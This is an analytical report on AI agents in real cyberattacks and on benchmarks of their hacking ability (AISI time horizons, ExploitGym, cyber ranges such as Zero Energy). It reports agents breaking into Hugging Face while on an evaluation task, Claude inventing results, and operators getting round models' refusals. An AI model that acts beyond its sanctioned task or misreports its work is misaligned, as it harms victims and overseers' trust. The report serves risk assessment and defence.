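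It also checked its own findings and discarded seven that were false. In the 2025 campaign, people did this checking. If Dream's account is right, agents had taken over one of the harder human tasks within a year. But Dream relied on files from the agents' workspace, including logs, and an agent's record of its own success can be wrong, as Claude's was in 2025.

People still played a part. The operators had to get past the models' refusals. According to Diana Kelley of the company Noma Security, people appear to have chosen the initial targets and objectives. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) quotes Cris Thomas, of the code security company Semgrep, as saying "There's still a human in there somewhere," and reports that Taiwan's ministry described a mixture of manual operations and agents.

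This conflicts with the description "fully autonomous", but perhaps not with Dream's evidence. The agents' files would record what the agents did, but might contain little about what the operators did by hand. The ministry investigated from the victims' side and could have seen both. The ministry's word, "hybrid", is probably the safer description of the whole attack, even if the agents worked alone for long stretches.

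The confirmed harm is again theft. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) says that the campaign "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Blanchard and Satter write only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities, and SecureWorld also describes scanning. The difference is important because scanning a network does not mean entering it. The activity could have been preparation for sabotage or ordinary espionage. The ministry said that the affected agencies had dealt with the attack, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

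Internal messages in simplified Chinese led Dream's researchers to suspect operators connected to China, but the company didn't name a group. The ministry said only that the attacks came from overseas.

| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 | Taiwan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People | Agents | People at first; unclear who added targets later |
| Planning | People and their framework set the phases, Claude the details | Agents | Mostly agents |
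| Carrying out the steps | Mostly Claude | Agents | Agents, with some manual work |
| Recovering from failure | Claude adapted, people checked its results | Agents | Mostly agents |
| Stopping | People controlled each main phase | Runs ended and the victim cut off access | Not publicly known |
| Known harm | Theft from a handful of organisations | Theft of code, data and credentials | Theft of accounts and personnel records |

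### Real misuse in 2026

By late 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI attack frameworks, which are scaffolds that use agents to automate stages of an attack. The incidents were at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

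The FBI issued a similar warning in December. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the targets. The FBI sees one of the frameworks, ARTEX, as a sign of a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). It wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but have a person approve payments.

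Switzerland has confirmed the first five attacks in the country that used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. The success rate of all such attacks is probably lower than four in five, because victims are much more likely to investigate a break-in than a failed attempt, and many failures probably never entered the count.

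CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which a Chinese-speaking criminal used a messaging app to instruct an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent scanned 460 targets, and the operation breached three organisations, or fewer than one in 150. A low success rate matters less to an attacker if each attempt costs almost nothing. The agent then exposed the attacker's own files by mistake, which a person watching it might have prevented.

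In another case, researchers found an agent that had been running unattended against Thailand's finance ministry, but they found no evidence that it had taken the ministry's files (Security Affairs, *Thailand’s Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*).

Google announced in November that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The tools were fast but left plenty of traces for investigators (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). That fits with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. After the espionage campaign and the attacks on Taiwan, this was at least the third attack in about a year to be given a label like this. People evidently disagree about what "fully automated" means, so it is better to ask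 about each job separately.

AI also continues to assist human hackers. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender that a Chinese espionage group has used AI to expand its collection of malware. AI helped make the tools, which people could then use in the ordinary way. Uren expects this could make it harder to tell which group is behind an attack. The AI Safety Newsletter describes hackers from Iran and China using AI to launch many more attacks, some on critical infrastructure in the US and UK.

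Threat reports probably overstate how common automation is relative to assistance. An agent that tries thousands of things in an hour leaves an unusual pattern in the victim's logs. If a person asks a chatbot for code, corrects it and uses it a week later, the victim may have no way to tell that a model helped. The chatbot's developer could notice, but only if the model ran on the developer's own computers.

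### How much models help people

A controlled study can measure a model's contribution better than these reports can. Meta ran one for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) with 62 of its employees, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet, then another of similar difficulty using both the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

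This was a small study of a model that is now far behind the best. The participants had practised by the time they got the model, so the order of the tasks should, if anything, have favoured it. The result is decent evidence that the chatbots of 2024 gave hackers little beyond what a search engine did, but it is almost no evidence about the agents of 2026.

If an agent is autonomous enough to complete an attack alone, a novice who can start it can achieve roughly what the agent can, and may only get in the way by interfering. Tests of the agent alone are then evidence of what novices could do, though incomplete, since a novice still has to get a capable model, overcome its refusals, choose a worthwhile victim and, in a crime for money, collect the proceeds without getting caught. Experts may gain differently, by supplying the judgement that agents lack. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd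 argues that an agent can map 21 systems in days but can't determine which ones matter to the organisation. That knowledge could be more useful than another exploit to an attacker seeking maximum disruption.

### Companies' interest in what they disclose

Much of this evidence comes from companies that could profit from it. Dream sells protection against cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models, and reports of expert-level hacking can make a model look capable. In its report, Anthropic recommends that security teams experiment with AI for defence and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively. A company can also benefit from revealing too little. OpenAI first admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the case. On 29 July,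 Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted OpenAI's short update with the victim's much fuller account.

The objection is strongest for the Taiwanese case. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders have had to rely on the company's interpretation. The ministry's statement confirms that the attacks happened and involved agents, but it also mentions manual work, so the independent evidence is stronger for the attacks themselves than for the claim that they were fully autonomous.

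The evidence about Claude's role in the 2025 campaign comes only from Anthropic. The company included facts that make its model look worse, such as the results that Claude invented. This is some reason to trust the report, but it doesn't verify the figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

The Hugging Face case has much better support. The victim described an autonomous attack before it knew that OpenAI was involved. When OpenAI's investigators later contacted the victim, the two companies found they had traced the same stolen credentials and the same outside account. METR then reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the investigation but gave it free use of its models.

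METR acknowledges several weaknesses in this arrangement. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from METR's report, though the two organisations agreed on the questions. METR's wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of its editing decisions. There was also too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in that analysis and thinks there are probably more. However, these problems affect the details of the agents' reasoning and cooperation much more than the basic finding, which the victim's records support.

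Some security specialists accept that the incidents are real but object to the alarm. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports experts' view that familiar security and policy measures can largely control the risks. The Taiwanese case partly supports this view, since Kelley points out that the agents relied on kinds of weakness that defenders know how to fix, such as poor passwords. But defenders also knew this before the attack, and the agents still found enough weaknesses to break into 85 accounts.

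## Skill on single hacking tasks and how fast it grows

An attack like the ones on Hugging Face and Taiwan's government consists of many tasks, such as working out what a program does or turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Tests of single tasks leave out much of what makes a real intrusion hard. But researchers have run them on one model after another for years, so they give the longest record of how quickly models are improving.

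### AISI's narrow tasks

AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its suite of single-skill tests contains 95 CTF tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The suite has four levels, based on the experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. A technical non-expert is presumably someone who is good with computers but has never worked in security.

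AISI built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. The tasks include writing exploits for memory flaws, attacking encryption, unpacking malware with disguised code, and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code).

In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert task before April 2025. By February 2026, every leading model could solve all the basic tasks. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on practitioner tasks 99 per cent of the time and on expert tasks 71.4 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, scored 68.6 per cent on the expert tasks, and the slightly older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 per cent.

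These expert scores are all consistent with 105 attempts, five at each of 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos Preview, too few to show that it was better. AISI had earlier reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview, which would put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

### How to calculate a time horizon

Scores at four difficulty levels don't show how fast models are improving, because nobody knows how much harder an expert task is than a practitioner task. Time horizons put all the tasks on one scale by measuring a task's length as the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

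AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how AISI calculates a model's time horizon. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then measured how often each model succeeded at each task. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so a curve fitted to the results gives an expected success rate for any length. The horizon is the length at which the expected rate falls to a chosen level, which is 80 per cent in AISI's main results.

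METR developed a version of this method for software tasks, and others have adapted it to hacking. It uses an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the length at which the model succeeds half the time), and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability of success to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, t = h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, this is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so a model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on half-hour tasks. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

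AISI gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it estimates would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks are similar to those in the suite and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The model itself may take more or less than 16 minutes. The estimate doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.5 can do 80 per cent of all hacking tasks that take a person 16 minutes, because models do badly at some tasks that people do quickly and do well at others that people find hard.

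### How fast the horizons have grown

AISI estimates growth by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each point in time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

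If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of 8 months gives about 2.8-fold annual growth, and 4.7 months gives about 5.9-fold. If a model starts with a horizon of 16 minutes, its successors would reach 45 minutes after one year and just over two hours after two years at the slower rate. At the faster rate, they would reach 94 minutes after one year and more than nine hours after two.

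Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and warned that the fitted curve is not a forecast.

The estimated doubling time nearly halved in three months and rests on only a few models, so AISI tested it by leaving out one model at a time. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth a year, so it doesn't depend on any single model. But this check can't detect an error that affects every model, such as overestimates of how long the hardest tasks take humans.

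Other researchers have made estimates with different tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate that combined five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested ten security professionals for its study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks, which need related skills.

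| Tasks | Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hacking benchmarks | Made in June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI's narrow suite | Made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI's narrow suite | Made in February 2026, from late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research's tasks | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research's tasks | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
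| METR's software tasks | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Estimates of how fast time horizons have grown recently are fairly consistent, but estimates of their length differ. In June 2025, Peters put the best models' 50 per cent horizon at six minutes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus Research's figure of 3.2 hours for the best models of early 2026. The second figure is 32 times the first, which would require five doublings in about eight months. With a doubling time of five months, the horizon would only have tripled.

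Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies measured horizons. Peters acknowledges that the earlier estimate gave models a single attempt, relied heavily on AI to estimate how long tasks take humans, and took all its longer tasks from CTF competitions. If a study overestimates every human time by a factor of two, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. This is a good reason to trust the doubling times more than any claim that models can now do "three-hour tasks".

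AISI doesn't appear to have published a new doubling time since May 2026. The closest thing to a later estimate is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This supports AISI's finding that both models beat the trend, though the two analyses share some data because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's tasks.

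### Where AISI's scale runs out

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Testers can find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80 per cent only if the model fails some of the tasks. If it passes everything, a horizon of 15 hours and one of 150 hours would fit the results almost equally well. This is why AISI's estimates for these two models have wide upper error bars.

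Six tasks would be too few even without this problem. A model that can solve only 80 per cent of all possible hacking tasks of this length would still have a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of being able to solve all six in the suite. Running the same six again wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about the tasks AISI didn't include.

AISI deliberately keeps the token limit low, both to make results comparable over time and because models without the limit succeed too often for AISI to calculate horizons. The reported horizons therefore understate what a model could do with more tokens and a better scaffold. They may also understate growth, since AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger limits.

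Errors in the human times could also have the opposite effect. If experts overestimated how long the hardest tasks take but judged the easy ones correctly, the newest models' estimated horizons would be too long and growth would look too fast. It seems safe to conclude that horizons on tasks like these were doubling in months rather than years up to early 2026. The difference between doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months matters little, and the suite can no longer be used to estimate the best models' horizons reliably.

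### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't measure further improvement. It still establishes a minimum level of skill, but it can't show how far a model exceeds that level or which of two top models is better. The small tasks that Irregular gave to GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are an example. Sol already averaged 94 per cent on simulated network attacks, so Astra could gain at most six points there, but it solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol on the harder FrontierCyber suite.

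A test can also saturate well below 100 per cent if some of its tasks have faulty instructions or no solution, since even a perfect hacker would fail those. Epoch AI thinks saturated tests partly explain why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Another reason is that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

Tests now saturate quickly. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Constantin (2026), *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered these tests "useless". But a saturated test is still useful for measuring weaker models. In July 2026, AISI used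 its narrow tasks to work out how far open-weight models were behind the leading closed ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Making tests harder keeps models from solving them for a while. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had expected the network to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did.

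### Contaminated tests

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. It is hard to avoid in hacking tests, because security researchers publish flaws, fixes and sometimes complete exploits. A memorized exploit may still help an attacker, since it works on unpatched systems. But a contaminated score is poor evidence that the model could exploit a new flaw.

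Testers can use flaws that became public after the model's training data ends, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench. This is probably the cleanest solution, but recent flaws are scarce (OpenAI used 20), and the next model's training data may include them. Testers can also keep their tasks private, though outsiders then can't check them. Epoch AI included an internal test from the security company XBOW in its index without being able to confirm how the test works.

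A newly written test avoids the problem at first, but models may soon solve nearly all of its tasks. OpenAI also ran Astra on SRE-Bench, a new test of reverse engineering. Astra solved 88.0 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, compared with 55.9 and 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The four-attempt score therefore already leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

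### CyberGym

CyberGym is a public benchmark of 1,507 old flaws in real software. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to write an input that makes the program crash. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version, which is meant to show that the model triggered the right flaw. Because the benchmark only tests reproducing flaws, a model can pass without finding a new one or gaining any access.

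GPT-5 scored highest in the paper that introduced CyberGym, at 22.0 per cent. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent in Anthropic's own run. The improvement is surely large, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because GPT-5 attempted only 300 of the tasks.

Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5 per cent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described. Leading models can cause some crash in more than 95 per cent of the programs, so much of the gap between 83 and 100 per cent may reflect the test's wording. CyberGym no longer appears among the hacking tests in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of Astra.

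### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the core (kernel) of the Linux operating system. Academic researchers designed the test with feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic describes it as a follow-on to CyberGym. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face.

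The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs forbidden code and retrieves a flag. Another model then reads the record and rejects the attempt if the exploit used a different flaw or copied a published attack. Most of the tasks have no complete public solution to memorise, which reduces contamination.

In May 2026, with a two-hour limit and standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5 per cent) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4 per cent). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. In September, OpenAI reported 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lifted the time limit for its own two models, so Astra's score is not strictly comparable with the best score in May. OpenAI says the limit makes little difference to its models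 because they work quickly, but Wang and colleagues found that Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

The developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. If they are right, Astra's score of 42.4 per cent means it had already solved between 61 and 71 per cent of the possible tasks, and one more rise of about the same size would saturate the test.

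The gap between models also depends on what counts as a success. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags and Mythos Preview 226, but the official score excludes attempts that used a flaw other than the intended one. That removed 90 of GPT-5.5's flags and 69 of Mythos Preview's, leaving 120 and 157. In some of the excluded cases the model found a more useful flaw nearby, and in others it dropped the intended flaw as unusable and searched the program for a new one. The official score is better for comparing models on the same problem. But an attacker can use any flaw that works, so the number of flags may be closer to the practical danger.

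A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Records of Opus 4.7's attempts show that it often gave up early after judging a flaw unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. Such models might score higher if they were more persistent or more willing, even if they learned nothing new about hacking.

Wang and colleagues took the tasks each model had solved and ran them again with the standard protections in current software turned on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The protections stopped most of these exploits, but a smaller share of the strongest model's. OpenAI's announcement gives no score for Astra with the protections on. That score would be a better measure of Astra's ability to attack well-maintained systems than the 42.4 per cent.

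### Finding flaws

CyberGym and ExploitGym give the model a flaw, so they are weak measures of how well it finds flaws by itself. In June 2026, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. FrontierCyber partly fills this gap, because many of its challenges require the model to find a new flaw, though some can be solved with a known one.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded in real software while companies were using Mythos Preview to check their code. The number was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the rise may come largely from more searching rather than from the model's greater skill at finding flaws.

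Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support the same conclusion. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. One program can't settle the matter, and curl had been checked so heavily that it may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. Mythos Preview also raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which would save time for anyone checking a long list of possible flaws, including an attacker.

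## Attacks on whole simulated networks

A model that can write a working exploit still has to get from the first machine it reaches to its target. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test this by setting a whole attack as one task. No model had finished either of AISI's two ranges before April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had finished a much harder range on every completed run. These are some of the strongest published results on automated attacks, but nobody was defending the networks.

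### Why a chain is harder than its steps

Suppose an attack has n steps, each step must succeed before the next can begin, and the attacker gets one try at each. If every step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. A model that scored 95 per cent on a test of the separate steps would therefore finish a 32-step attack about one time in five (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

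| Success rate per step | Whole attack, one try per step | Whole attack, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | Over 99% |

Small improvements in single steps can make a large difference to the whole attack. Raising the success rate on each step from 95 to 99 per cent would hardly show on a nearly saturated test, but it makes the 32-step attack almost four times as likely to succeed. Being able to retry helps even more. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and can retry it once does as well as one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time without retries.

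A retry helps only if the model detects that the step failed, and it is often unclear whether it did. For example, a search that finds no weakness may mean there is none, or that the model searched badly. If the model has misunderstood the system, its second try will probably fail for the same reason as its first. It also has to recognise dead ends before it runs out of time or money, without giving up too early on routes that would have worked.

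Long attacks also produce more text than a model can work with at once, so the scaffold has to summarize earlier work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens that depend on such summaries. A password found in the first hour might become useful only in the tenth, and if the summary leaves it out, the model may have no record of finding it.

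Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well at writing code or analysing a network but fail when they have to put such tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or fix their own errors. Irregular infers that tests of single tasks underestimate the operational risk. It seems more natural to infer that they overestimate it, since a test that hides a weakness makes the model look more dangerous than it is. *AgentCyberRange*, a set of cyber ranges published in June 2026, points to similar weaknesses. The agents broke into realistic web applications and made some progress through internal networks, but their results varied a lot between runs, and they struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in.

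### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says that NCSC reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of one. In April, AISI announced that Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

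AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5's result is less certain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's original figure of 2 in 10, but AISI's May post gives 3 in 10 and doesn't explain the change. The difference hardly matters, because ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 20 per cent success rate from a 30 per cent one.

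Even the rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes in their twenty attempts about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer version also finished AISI's second range, which the older one couldn't, so the improvement is probably real.

In the simple model of a chain, a 30 per cent chance of finishing 32 steps corresponds to a 96.3 per cent success rate on each step, and a 60 per cent chance corresponds to 98.4 per cent. This model fits the detailed results badly. At 96.3 per cent per step, failed attempts should have ended after about 12 steps on average, but Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts averaged about 18. This is probably because the steps are not equally hard, and Mythos Preview got through most of the early ones before getting stuck at a few difficult ones. If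 so, scores on a range can jump suddenly, because a language model that learns to pass one difficult step may then complete the rest.

*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that by August the strongest closed models were completing the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts, and one open-weight model had completed it in one out of ten.

The Last Ones is a much better test of automation than a CTF task, because the agent must plan, keep track of what it finds and recover from mistakes over a long attack. But AISI deliberately made the network vulnerable and built in a route through it. The attack also ends in theft, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model could do lasting damage.

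### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is closer to what people fear most from a destructive attack because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as having seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range, as did GPT-5.5 when AISI first tested that model. The newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

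The newer version finished the 32-step range, The Last Ones, twice as often as it finished the seven-step Cooling Tower. In the simple model, its results correspond to a success rate per step of about 84 per cent on Cooling Tower and 98 per cent on The Last Ones. A step in Cooling Tower is evidently much more work, so the number of steps is a poor way to compare the difficulty of different ranges.

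The early failures were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. AISI explained that Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's office-style computer systems, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. An attacker who already had access to the industrial part of a network might have got further with the same model.

The later successes show that a model can carry out a simulated industrial attack from start to finish without human help, but they are weak evidence about physical damage. A model that can send commands to a machine may still be unable to identify which command would break it, or predict whether a separate safety device would shut it down first. Equipment also varies widely between real plants, and staff may notice a fault and take over by hand. We can't learn from a small simulation without defenders how often these obstacles would stop an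 attack. The successes do weaken the argument that industrial systems are too unfamiliar for language models to attack.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and NCSC helped review the design.

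In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes the test set-up from AISI's technical report. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and automatic protection on individual machines. The agent started on a computer connected to the network, without a username or password for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows computers and recover a particular secret as proof. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal.

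| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. The model succeeded in the other 11.

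These results are much more reliable than those on The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would win twelve times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher. If the attack needed as many steps as The Last Ones and allowed no retries, a 78 per cent success rate would require the model to get each step right more than 99 per cent of the time. It is much more likely that the Astra models often failed at something and found another way. But all the runs were on the same network, so they show only that the models can beat Zero Energy reliably, not that they can beat most networks like it.

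As well as applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It matters because a network without a planted route may require a model to work out something new, whereas a planted route rewards it for recognising a familiar kind of weakness. The behaviour also makes it less likely that the models had simply memorised a solution.

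Several headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would use the time human experts take to break into the same network.

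GPT-6 Astra came out in September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and needed little more than a third of the time and about 40 per cent of the money. Both models succeeded every time, so the success rate doesn't show this improvement. Until AISI builds a harder range, time and cost can still be used to measure progress.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI hasn't yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google.

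AISI believes the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. NCSC went further in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), arguing that the progress of leading models changes the risks for all organisations.

### How Zero Energy differed from a real attack

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. A mistake in the network's set-up probably helped the models most. It gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold in the network.

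Another test suggests that this could make a large difference. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models both with and without a stolen employee login, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Claude Mythos and three other models took full control of the network, but only Mythos did so from outside without a login. The Astra models were not among the leading entries. They might well have broken into Zero Energy from outside too, but the published runs can't show that. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

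The result still has some value despite the set-up error. Attackers often get a foothold by other means, such as buying a password, and a network reviewed by experts could plausibly still contain an unnoticed mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the extra access but failed.

The test was also easier because nobody was defending the network. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system investigated suspicious activity or tried to stop the attack. A median run of 15.4 hours would give an alert security team a good deal of time to act, but would give much less to a company whose only security specialist works only office hours. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that even a long run does not always leave enough time, since OpenAI's agents gained wide administrative control in less than 13 hours.

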